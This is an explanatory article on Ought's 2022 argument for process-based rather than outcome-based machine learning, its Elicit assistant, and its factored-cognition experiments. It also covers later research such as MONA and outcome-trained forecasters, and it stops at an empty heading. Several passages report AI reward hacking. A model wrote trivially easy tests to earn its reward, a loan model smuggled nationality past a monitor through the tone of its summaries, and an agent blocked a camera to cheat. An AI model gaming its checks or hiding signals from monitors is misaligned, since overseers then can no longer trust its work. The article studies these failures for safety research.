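# Ought's case for process-based machine learning and its test in Elicit

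## Ought and language models in 2022

Ought was a non-profit machine learning lab in the United States that worked on using AI for careful reasoning. In April 2022 two of its leaders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* that developers should build AI systems out of steps that people can understand and check, instead of training them only to produce results that score well. Ought's product Elicit, a research assistant that finds academic papers and answers questions about them, was meant to show the idea working. The language models of the time, which were far weaker than those of 2026, shaped both the argument and the product.

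### The lab and its funders

Stuhlmüller founded Ought after a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT and a postdoctoral position at Stanford, according to Ought's staff page. The lab was running by May 2018, when Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended a first grant of $525,000. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, which also reproduces the earlier write-ups, describes a new charity with a mission to "leverage machine learning to help people think." Byun, who came from financial services, co-founded Ought in 2019, according to *Jungwon Byun*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. That was a year after the first grant, so the title of co-founder presumably reflects her part in building up the lab rather than in legally establishing it.

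By 2022 Ought stated its mission more ambitiously, as "to automate and scale open-ended reasoning." Open-ended reasoning here means work such as weighing evidence, planning and forecasting, where no answer key exists. Ought wanted AI to become more useful for such work than for persuading people or holding their attention.

Open Philanthropy followed its first grant with $1,000,000 over two years in November 2019 and another $1,593,333 in January 2020. The wiki entry *Ought* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also lists $5 million from the Future Fund, nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, all by July 2022. In all, Ought received about $9 million in four years. Most of this money came from people worried about advanced AI, which helps to explain why Ought presented a tool for literature reviews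 together with a theory about AI catastrophe. The funding also gave the lab some freedom. When a reader asked whether Ought should care less about commercial success, the reply was that a non-profit had no obligation to make a commercially successful product.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), supplied much of the thinking behind Ought's research. He also sat on its board, made a grant to it himself and advised Open Philanthropy, which listed his enthusiasm among its reasons for its 2018 grant to Ought. The early funding is therefore weak evidence that outsiders had examined Ought's approach and found it sound, because Open Philanthropy relied partly on the judgement of the man who had inspired it.

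### Factored cognition

Ought's research began with the hypothesis that people or machines can do hard reasoning by splitting it into small, self-contained tasks that each require little knowledge of the whole. This hypothesis is called factored cognition.

The lab explains the idea with a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. A person with 15 minutes and a computer can look things up and do some calculations, but can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. They could do more if they could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, these two levels make 10,100 helpers, none of whom works for more than 15 minutes. The open question is which tasks such a tree of helpers could and couldn't do. The physics example shows the difficulty. Someone has to find a way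 to spread the understanding of a field over thousands of helpers who each have no time to learn it.

Ought cared about this because of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Christiano's plan for training AI. Researchers would record how people think when they work on small, explicit tasks, train a model to imitate them, and then apply the model repeatedly to build up answers to larger questions. The plan works only if thinking can be broken into small tasks.

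Between 2018 and 2020 Ought tested the hypothesis with human participants. It then turned to language models, which could do some of the small tasks themselves, and by April 2022 Elicit was the only project of a team of eight, as the lab reported in *Most important takeaways* (2022). (In 2023 Ought spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.)

### Language models and how developers train them

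A language model is a program that predicts text. In an essay for the OECD, Byun and Stuhlmüller give the example of the words "The dog chased the". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, gave "cat" a 12% chance of being the next word, "man" 6% and "car" 5%. Developers train such a model by having it predict a very large body of text, mostly from the web, a few characters at a time. After each wrong prediction, the training program changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make the right characters a little more likely. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

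A user gives the model a text, called the prompt, and the model outputs a continuation of it. Many tasks can be written this way. Byun and Stuhlmüller wrote a prompt that paired two definitions with the words they define ("Freely exchangeable or replaceable: Fungible" was one) and ended with a third definition, of a person or thing that precipitates an event. GPT-3 continued with "Catalyst". Its predecessor GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced "A firestorm later". Elicit's prompts in 2022 were mostly plain instructions. One told the model to answer a question from an extract of a research paper, to keep to what the extract supported, and to say so if the extract did not mention the answer. The prompt then gave the paper's title, the extract and the question, and ended with the word "Answer:".

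Developers can also finetune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples of a specific task. Ought finetuned a version of GPT-3 to generate the column in Elicit that showed what each paper implied about the user's question. The training set had roughly 2,000 examples, each with a question, an abstract and a suitable takeaway.

In this kind of finetuning, people show the model examples of good answers. Developers can instead score the final result and let the training program adjust the system in whatever way raises the score. This is called end-to-end optimization when the system has several parts and a single overall score drives the changes in all of them. It doesn't require any of the parts to do a job that a person would recognize.

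Reinforcement learning is a common way to train on a score. The system tries something and receives a number as its reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. For language models, the reward often comes from a second model. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Ought, describes the process. People compare pairs of outputs, a "reward model" learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the language model to score highly on the reward model.

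A system can raise any score without doing what the score was meant to stand for, which is called gaming a measure. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives, as one example of training on outcomes, a search engine that its developers tune until users rate the results highly. If users tend to rate a page highly when it agrees with what they already believe, tuning will move such pages up the list, even if nobody intends it to. Ratings will rise and the developers will think the search engine has improved, but a user who wants to know whether a supplement is safe will get worse information than before.

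### What the models of 2022 could not do

Elicit ran largely on GPT-3 and related models. By the end of 2022, Ought was also using text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 family model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. These models had three weaknesses that matter for the argument.

The most mechanical limitation was the context window, which OpenAI defines as the maximum number of tokens a model can work with in one request. A token is a fragment of text, about 3.5 characters long by the rule of thumb in *Factored Cognition Primer*, Ought's tutorial for programmers (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022). For text-davinci-002, the prompt and the answer together could be at most 4,096 tokens, which is some 14,000 characters, or perhaps 2,300 words. Many research papers are two or three times as long, so the model could not process one of them in a single request, let alone the dozens of papers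 that a literature review needs.

The models also invented facts. In late 2021 Ought worked on getting GPT-3 to answer a researcher's question in one sentence, based on a paper's abstract. Stuhlmüller and Byun reported in *The plan for Elicit* (2022) that some of the answers had no support in the abstract, although it contained everything the model needed. Finetuning made the answers more relevant and easier to follow, but at first it also made the model invent facts more often. Several rounds of training on better examples brought misrepresentations down to about 10%, which Ought called "obviously still unacceptable." Stuhlmüller and Byun described GPT-3 as capable but unaligned, because it could have copied out the most relevant sentence instead. That reading is plausible, but they offered no test to distinguish misalignment from unreliability.

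The model also did poorly at reasoning over several steps. Stuhlmüller and colleagues gave it a school math problem about a baker who makes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so that each person gets 6. The model put the probability that 6 was correct at 7%. Adding the full worked solution to the prompt raised that only to 32%.

### Why one question took many calls

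A programmer who wanted more from such a model had to call it many times, giving it a small job each time. The tutorial shows how this works for a question about a long paper. The program asks the model whether each paragraph answers the question. It then puts the three paragraphs with the highest probability of "yes" into a new prompt and asks for the answer. A paper of 60 paragraphs takes 61 calls. Stuhlmüller and colleagues tested the program on a paper about a trial of mass antibiotic treatment for young children in Africa, asking who had taken part. The model gave the opening paragraph a 2% probability of answering the question and a later one 47%. It correctly answered that the participants were children aged 1 to 59 months, but its output stopped partway through the minimum weight.

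Splitting a task could also help when length was not the problem. When asked in a single call about the effect of creatine, a dietary supplement, on cognition, the model replied that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. A second version of the program had the model write five subquestions and answer each in a separate call, then added those answers to the prompt. The model then replied that the evidence is mixed, with some studies finding better memory and reaction time and others finding no effect. This looks like an improvement, but it is a single demonstration. Like the first answer, the subanswers came from the model's training, and the program did not look up papers at any step.

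In 2022, developers had a practical reason to split tasks that was unrelated to safety: the models were too weak to do complex tasks in a single call. Reppert and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that systems built from many understandable steps were ahead for this reason, but that training on outcomes would eventually "crush" them on performance unless somebody built much better tools for the step-by-step approach. The advantage of splitting tasks would shrink as models improved, and developers would then need another reason to keep building in steps.

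### The posts of April 2022

Ought published Stuhlmüller and Byun's general argument for process-based machine learning on 6 April 2022. *The plan for Elicit* followed three days later and described the lab's progress and roadmap. They wrote that the argument contained almost no new ideas, and that credit for any new ones belonged mainly to Christiano and to Jon Uesato, a machine learning researcher. Later that year, Uesato co-wrote a direct comparison of process-based and outcome-based feedback on math word problems.

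Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that process-based systems, in which people directly supervise understandable steps, make AI useful for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy, where nobody can train on results because the results are not available. In the longer run, they argued, these systems avoid the catastrophes that could follow if powerful outcome-based systems, trained end to end on final results, gamed their measures. They also held that both approaches tend to become entrenched once developers adopt them, the outcome-based one much more strongly. Because it was still undecided in 2022 which approach the most powerful systems would follow, they concluded that it was crucial to push toward process-based training at once.

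## What counts as process-based and what counts as outcome-based

Ought defined process-based systems as those built on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps", and outcome-based systems as those built on "end-to-end optimization, with supervision of final results." A task decomposition is a plan that splits a large task into subtasks and says how to combine their answers. Ought treated the two kinds of system as ends of a spectrum and expected most real systems to fall between them.

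### A literature review as a process

Ought's main illustration is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or harm them. They might proceed like this:

1. Clarify the question: what kind of iron, what benefits they hope for, and how they will decide whether to take it.
2. Search for papers that might be relevant.
3. Ask of each study whether it addresses the question in people like them, whether it is a randomized controlled trial (which assigns treatments by chance) or a meta-analysis that pools such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
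4. Throw out every study that fails any of these tests.
5. If any studies remain, write a summary that explains their evidence.
6. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

Ought admitted that this is far from a great process. Its advantage is that another person can check it partway through. If a study of pregnant women gets past step 3 when the reader is a 70-year-old man, a checker can spot the mistake without knowing whether iron would help him.

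The steps can also be much smaller. In Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum in August 2022, the lab split the question "Was this a double-blind study?" into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. The question about participants led to whether there was a placebo, then to which paragraphs discuss placebos, and finally to whether a given paragraph states that there was a placebo. For a question that small, a model would typically return a confidence level and point to the relevant phrases. Either the system's designer or the system itself can do the splitting, since Ought treated decomposition as another subtask.

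Ought compared this kind of trust to engineers' confidence in the James Webb Space Telescope, which they expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. The comparison is a little too favourable to process. Engineers understand modules partly because they have tested them, so their confidence in the plan also rests on evidence about results.

### Three conditions that can come apart

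A process-based system must meet three conditions. People must be able to understand its steps. Somebody must supervise the steps directly, by demonstrating, checking or rewarding them. And the system must not be optimized end to end, which means that no training procedure may adjust all the steps together to raise a score on the final result. Ought's 2022 definition only implies this third condition, by contrasting process-based systems with outcome-based ones, but Reppert and colleagues included it explicitly when they described process supervision in 2023.

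A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose a developer builds the iron review as a chain of models, one for each step, and never looks at what they produce. The steps are understandable, but nobody supervises them. If the developer then trains the whole chain on user ratings, the model that judges risk of bias may start to let through weak studies whose conclusions users like, even though it is still labeled "risk of bias". Or an expert might supervise a system by grading every recommendation it makes, though nobody can understand how it arrives at them.

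A developer can supervise every step and still optimize the whole. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passes them, with a reward for each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action for later rewards as well as its own, so the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, which made the reward for the code easier to earn. When the researchers kept the same rewards but stopped the reward for the code from influencing the test-writing step, the model wrote good tests. Replying to a comment on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's post about the paper, the team called passing rewards backwards in time "a semi-orthogonal axis" to the choice between process and outcome feedback.

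### MuZero: parts with names but no fixed meaning

Ought's main example of an outcome-based system is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games and video games. The example is useful because a diagram of MuZero looks process-based. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three parts. A representation function turns the board position into an internal state, which is an array of numbers. A dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible move, and computes the next internal state and any immediate reward. A prediction function estimates from an internal state which moves are promising and who is likely to win. To choose a move in a board game, MuZero chains these functions together to run 800 simulations of how play might continue.

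Training doesn't require the dynamics function to model how the game works. It adjusts all three functions jointly so that their predictions of moves, values and rewards match what search and actual play produce. The internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", so the state after an imagined move need not correspond to any arrangement of stones on a board. MuZero still matched AlphaZero, an earlier superhuman program that, unlike MuZero, had the rules, at Go, chess and shogi.

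Researchers can train models to make such states more meaningful. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), researchers trained MuZero models for five games together with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from the internal state. With the decoder, MuZero played slightly better at Go and Gomoku, and its results on video games varied. Making states readable therefore doesn't have to weaken play much, at least in games, but the researchers had to add readability to the training as a separate aim.

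MuZero also shows that the frequency of feedback can't define the spectrum. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning, defines process supervision as a reward at each step and outcome supervision as a single total reward for the whole sequence. By that definition, MuZero receives process supervision when it plays a video game, where it earns points along the way, and outcome supervision when it plays Go, where only the final result counts. By Ought's definition, it is outcome-based in both cases, because nobody checks whether any part does the job its name describes.

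### Search, question-answering and business advice

Ought sketched three further systems, each in an outcome-based, a process-based and an intermediate version.

| System | Outcome-based | Process-based | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Tune a neural network until users rate the retrieved documents highly | Split "Is this result trustworthy?" into questions such as whether the author is an expert, and train a network for each | Keep the separate questions, but use user ratings to set the weight of each answer |
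| Question-answerer | Train one network to turn questions into answers | Train separate networks to write search queries, pick extracts and summarize, each on human demonstrations or feedback | Keep the separate steps, but learn whichever queries lead to highly rated final answers |
| Business adviser | Train on later returns from trades, product launches and hiring | Imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor with AI tools | Imitate such decisions, but use predicted long-term results to choose between equally good ones |

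The intermediate search engine uses ratings only in what Ought called a "tiny" network that mixes the answers. But if users favour agreeable pages, fitting this network to their ratings could reduce the weight on expertise almost to zero. The ranking would then be hardly better than the outcome-based version's, even though every other part still worked correctly.

The outcome-based and process-based versions of the business adviser differ in when someone judges the decision. Training on returns rewards actions that look good in hindsight, including careless decisions that happened to turn out well. The process-based adviser learns only from what a supervisor could defend beforehand. The intermediate version adds a forecast of long-term results, which comes from what Ought called a "black-box predictor" in the copy of the post on its own website. A supervisor could follow the reasons for every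 option on the shortlist without learning why the system picked one of them.

### Where WebGPT belongs

Ought gave WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing version of GPT-3, as a real example of the intermediate question-answerer. It said that such a system learns the strategies that lead to highly rated answers and does not imitate human search queries. This is wrong about WebGPT. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that the work began with collecting about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based browser, and that the model was trained to imitate their commands, including their search queries.

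Only then did final answers come in. The researchers gathered about 21,500 comparisons in which people said which of two answers they preferred, and used most of them to train a reward model. They tried two ways of using its scores. In one, reinforcement learning adjusted the browsing model to raise the score at the end of each session. In the other, the imitating model answered the same question up to 64 times and the reward model picked the best attempt, with no further training of the browsing model. People preferred the picked answers to those of the plain imitator 68% of the time, against 58% for the reinforced model. The best version of WebGPT therefore learned its steps from people and used the outcome score only to choose among finished answers. (Reppert and colleagues described this correctly in 2023.)

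WebGPT's process is also more readable than its place in the middle of the spectrum suggests. At each step, the model receives a written summary of the current page and its progress, then issues one command, such as a search, a click or a quotation. The next summary is its only memory of earlier steps. Anyone can read the whole session. But the people who compared answers judged only the answers and their references, so they would not have penalized strange steps that led to a good answer.

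### When each step is a black box

The boundary is harder to draw when a step is a neural network that developers trained on outcomes. Ought conceded that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, since training shapes each layer to make the whole network work well. It placed Eric Drexler's proposal for "comprehensive AI services" between process-based and outcome-based systems because each service has a clear role, but its developers train it on outcomes.

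In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes (2023) turned this into an objection. An AI might think, print a plan, think again and print the next step. The printouts together look like a process, but each one is the outcome of thinking that nobody can see, so calling the arrangement process-based is "almost a shell game". A participant in the AMA similarly worried that the submodels might themselves be misaligned.

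Ought's answer was to keep the hidden part small by using small models with well-specified tasks, because these are easier to test and have less room for concealed scheming. It also said that reducing end-to-end training would help, even though nobody could avoid it completely. This is reasonable for a model that only detects whether a paragraph mentions a placebo. It is weaker for a step such as "write a summary that explains the evidence", which is one line of the iron review but involves most of the judgement. It also fits Elicit imperfectly, since one of Elicit's models, text-davinci-002, was neither small nor limited to one task. A reader of the original post asked whether finetuned models of this kind have the safety profile of process-based or outcome-based systems. Ought's definitions don't settle that, because they don't limit how much computation may happen inside a step.

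### When a rating of a step is also a result

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish process supervision from outcome supervision by asking whether the rating of a step depends on what actually happened after it. Without this test, process supervision may seem to be only outcome supervision on a smaller scale, because a person's rating of a step is a number that training can raise like any other score.

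They describe six ways to rate an action, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. An overseer can ask whether the action would help them complete the task in their own way. Less restrictively, they can predict how useful the action will be if the AI continues from there, without observing what the AI does next. They can also leave that prediction to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. The last three ratings depend on results. The overseer can complete the task in a simulator, or let the AI do so, and rate the action by how well that went. In the sixth method, the AI completes the task in the real world and the overseer passes back the reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

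A rating of a single step can still measure the outcome, as one experiment shows. A model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted repayment perfectly, and a monitor penalized summaries that revealed it. When another language model rated the summaries without seeing the decision, the trained model did not use nationality. The researchers then rated each summary by having a frozen model make the loan decision and scoring the result, and the trained model learned to convey nationality through the summary's sentiment.

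It's unclear how far along this range a developer can safely go. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried ratings from a trained classifier in a small grid game where an agent can cheat by blocking a camera. His best run showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact ratings in the original work. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, while the original runs took about a million, so his agent may not have trained long enough to learn either the task or the cheat.

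Some recent methods deliberately derive judgements of steps from outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 3,200 examples labelled only for outcomes. It scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in the steps of worked solutions. This is process supervision in the sense that the model judges steps, but Farquhar and colleagues would rule it out as a source of ratings, because they exclude step rewards that developers have reverse-engineered from outcomes. The results give some support to their caution, since shortcuts in the outcome labels limited how well the model learned to judge steps.

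### When developers tune steps against the right answer

Ought's development method is also hard to classify. Reppert and colleagues ran a chain of language-model calls to answer questions, found the step that caused an error, improved it and ran the chain again. They said they always had access to the correct answer, so final accuracy guided the design of the steps, as a training score would.

The difference from end-to-end training is that a person made the changes and could explain each one. A developer who sees that a program has picked the wrong paragraph will repair the selection step, and that step will still select paragraphs. End-to-end training doesn't have to preserve each step's job. But the difference depends on the developer's restraint. Someone who tries hundreds of wordings and keeps whichever scores best is doing end-to-end optimization by hand, and Reppert and colleagues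 hoped that language models would eventually take over most of this work. A fair test is whether the developer would reject a change that raised accuracy but left a step without a clear job.

### The taxonomy of 2023

In an appendix to their paper, Reppert and colleagues listed the ways "process" and "supervision" can vary, because both terms were used loosely. By process they meant the explicit reasoning that a language model performs to reach an answer. Its steps may bring in more of a long paper, call on a tool such as web search, or apply several criteria to one question. The developer, the user or the model may design the process, or a developer may supply possible steps for the model to choose from. The process may be meant to produce better answers, follow an ideal way of reasoning, or make supervision easier. These purposes can conflict, because the most accurate chain of steps may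 not be the one a careful researcher would endorse.

The remaining dimension of process is causality, meaning whether the reasoning led to the answer. Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. Suppose a model has a whole paper in its prompt, writes that the researchers assigned participants by lot, and concludes that the study is a randomized trial. It may have taken the conclusion from the paper's title, in which case it would have given the same answer with different reasoning or none. Correcting the written reasoning then might not correct whatever produced the answer. As a remedy, Reppert and colleagues proposed having one model call write the reasoning and giving it to a second call that has no other information from which to solve the task. If the second call gets the answer right, the reasoning must have been part of the cause.

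This test is demanding, but passing it is still not enough. The second model may remember a well-known trial from its training, in which case it had other information. There is a deeper problem in the loan experiment, where the decision depended on the summary alone, but the summary influenced it through a signal in the tone that a person checking the plain meaning of the words would miss.

Reppert and colleagues define supervision as checking the outputs or behaviour of individual steps. Its goal may be to repair the decomposition, to catch errors while the system runs, to decide whether to trust a final answer, or to produce a training signal. The supervisor may be the developer, the user or a language model, and may or may not have access to the right answer. In their experiments, the developer supervised steps to repair the decomposition and had the right answers. Ought's general argument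 concerns tasks where nobody has the right answer and where supervising steps shapes how models are trained. The experiments could therefore show that decomposition improves accuracy, but they could not test whether people can judge steps well without knowing the right answer.

### An architecture and a way of training

Ought used "process-based" to describe both an architecture built from readable steps and a training method that gives feedback on steps. Byrnes noticed the difference while trying to understand a version of the idea from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who had cited Ought's post. Under Karnofsky's rule, an AI without access to the outside world may brainstorm for five hours in ways nobody can follow, then propose sending an email. A person judges some of these proposals before anyone acts on them, and training adjusts only what the AI did since its previous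 proposal. The training is process-based even though nobody can read the system's process. The version of WebGPT trained with reinforcement learning is nearly the reverse, since anyone can read its steps but its reward comes from the final answer.

Later uses of "process-based" leaned toward describing how a model is trained. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses "process supervision" for feedback on each step in a chain of thought, which one model can write in a single call. What a developer can promise depends on which meaning applies. Readable steps help a user find where an answer went wrong, even if the models behind those steps learned from outcomes. If feedback on each step ignores later results, a model loses one reason to set up a trick several steps ahead, whether or not anyone can read its thinking in between. Elicit in 2022 was process-based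 mainly in its architecture. Ought's developers laid out the steps, and general-purpose models trained by other organizations did much of the work inside them.

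## The argument from tasks whose results cannot be measured

Ought had one reason to supervise steps that did not depend on AI ever becoming dangerous. Developers train most easily on tasks that give quick results, so AI might become very good at persuading people while remaining mediocre at helping them think. Ought wanted to shift that balance, and used the term "differential capabilities" for advancing some AI abilities relative to others. Its argument has five parts:

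1. People need AI's help with long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research.
2. The results of such work arrive late or never, so developers can't train on them.
3. Developers can train on quick results, so AI will improve faster at tasks such as persuading people and holding their attention.
4. A designer or an AI system can reduce long tasks to short ones, which people can demonstrate or judge.
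5. Supervising the short tasks therefore lets AI catch up on the long ones.

The second premise goes back at least to a 2019 talk in which Stuhlmüller argued that developers could train machine learning systems only where they had clear metrics or could easily give feedback on outputs. A company training a model to keep people watching videos learns within the hour whether it worked, but anyone training a model to predict a vaccine's consequences over 30 years has to wait 30 years for the first results.

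Even the first premise met some resistance, because better planning also helps people with bad plans. A reader of Ought's summary of its work asked whether Elicit would make careless companies, militaries and governments more competent. Ought replied that easy access to good reasoning should help careless people notice unintended consequences, and that it monitored how people used the product. The reader remained uneasy, since powerful actors had rarely cared enough even about risks they could foresee, such as pandemics. Ought's reply addresses harm done through ignorance, but not harm that people understand and accept.

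### Programming in ten-minute turns

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and Ought called this reduction the fundamental problem in building a process-based system. Ought's experiments with human participants, all from before 2022, are the most direct evidence on whether people can carry out the reduction.

The first was a relay, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a code editor, then handed both to someone who had not seen the work. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

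A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and solved four. The 41 players in the longest chain made substantial progress but never found the bug, which was in a single line of code. A newcomer with ten minutes had little chance of spotting it in a large program.

One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes using the whole turn to read them. The best turns came when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The reduction premise requires exactly this kind of job, but somebody had to understand the problem well enough to see that such a test would help.

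Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relay with inexperienced players was probably less efficient than working alone, though they had not compared the two rigorously and players might have improved with practice. Goldhaber later added that the experiment provided little evidence about the larger hypothesis, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the failures. The players also took turns working on a whole problem, whereas factored cognition calls for subtasks that make sense to someone who has never seen the problem.

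### Judging answers in pieces

Ought's next experiments did isolate the subtasks. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) reports that breaking down any interesting task in this way required extremely large trees of work. So in March 2019 the lab stopped asking participants to produce answers in pieces and asked them to evaluate finished answers in pieces instead. It reasoned that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku.

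In the new setup, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers, one honest and the other meant to trick the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question produced a new pair of answers for another judge to choose between in the same way. The experts could not lie about quotations from the review.

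These trees grew too large as well. In one, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions and 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good strategies as they played, but the strategies they found were mostly specific to the game. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought then tried a much simpler experiment. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for instance that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations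 that might undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review then estimated how likely a single step was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges' combined estimate was high enough at every step.

Ought analysed 2,722 judgements of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With full arguments and Ought's preferred settings, 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones were accepted, so 69% of the verdicts were correct. Rejecting every claim would have been correct 51% of the time.

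That is a modest and fragile success. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Under those settings, a step passed if almost the lowest estimate anyone gave for it exceeded 23%. When Ought used the median estimate and a threshold of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Shorter arguments, with quotations but no subclaims, reached 65% at their own best settings. The argument for process-based systems depends on splitting further to handle harder questions, and a difference of four percentage points on 49 arguments can't show that this helps. Some judges of the longer arguments also had more text to judge from.

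Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle because judges disagreed so much about the same step. Ought expected larger trees and clearer instructions to improve the results. It also warned that its own staff had written the claims and the arguments, and picked claims that suited trees of this size.

### Reasoning that does not split

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The full review made it clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, since one character is a college graduate and other remarks point the same way. But the second expert could not fit these scattered hints into a 200-character rebuttal. Judges also had trouble noticing missing evidence.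 Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted at one setting, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked the absence of something the claim needed.

A longer rebuttal would have fixed the case of the activists. The harder problem is that whoever splits a task must decide what each helper needs to know before anyone has done the work. Suppose a government asks whether raising the retirement age will save money over 30 years, and an adviser splits the question into forecasts of population, employment and pension costs. The helper on employment learns that many people in their sixties look after their grandchildren. If these grandparents keep working, young parents may have fewer children, which changes the population forecast. The helper doesn't know that anyone is forecasting population, so the finding never reaches the person who needs it. A single analyst working on the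 whole question might notice the connection. The adviser could add a step for it, but only after seeing the connection, and on a new question such connections are much of what nobody yet understands.

This argument is strong against small trees with a fixed plan. It is weaker against a system that can revise its plan after each round of answers or use a very large number of helpers. Ought's original thought experiment had more than 10,000 helpers, and even the relay, with 103 players, was far too small to test a system of that size. The experiments therefore leave the hypothesis open. Ought also claimed in 2022 only that AI could help with long tasks "if we can reliably reduce" them to short ones, a condition that its work with human participants had not met.

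### Forecasters that learn from results

Forecasting was Ought's first example of a task without usable results, but researchers have since trained language models on how the forecast events turned out. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and rewarded it according to what happened. They described the outcomes as very noisy and delayed. Even so, the model matched or beat o1, a much stronger general model from OpenAI, and its bets returned more than 10% in a simulation of trading on the market.

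Rewards in this kind of work often come from the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so a model can't improve its average score by overstating its confidence.

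Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Future-as-Label* that time provides supervision without human labeling, since every forecast about a checkable event can eventually be compared with what happened. Their training improved a model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. The trained model also beat one from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

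Later projects also used results to train the research behind a forecast. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search the web for evidence on more than 2,100 resolved questions, while filters hid anything published after each question's cutoff date. With the Brier score as its reward, the model cut its search attempts from 3.8 per question to 2.25, and its calibration improved by 30–40%. It outperformed four larger commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5, though newer models existed by then. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes using an event's outcome to supervise an agent's decisions at several dates before the event. In *FutureWorld* (2026), agents forecast events that had not yet happened and learned from the outcomes as they came in. All three models trained this way improved over successive days.

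Ought's second premise was too broad. When the outcome of an event is known within months, developers can train a model on it. This training teaches the model something about how to gather evidence, which Ought had expected to teach through demonstrations and feedback on steps.

AI forecasters have also nearly caught up with the best people on such questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935), after leading by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines compete directly,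 on 20 August 2026, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places.

Results on ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, were similar in July 2026. Several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, although the institute had to extrapolate from superforecasters' predictions it had last collected in 2024. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, writes subquestions and search queries, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and has another model evaluate their reasoning. This design looks much like a process-based system. The contests show how accurate AI forecasts have become, but not how much of that accuracy comes from training on outcomes and how much from splitting up the work.

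### From months to decades

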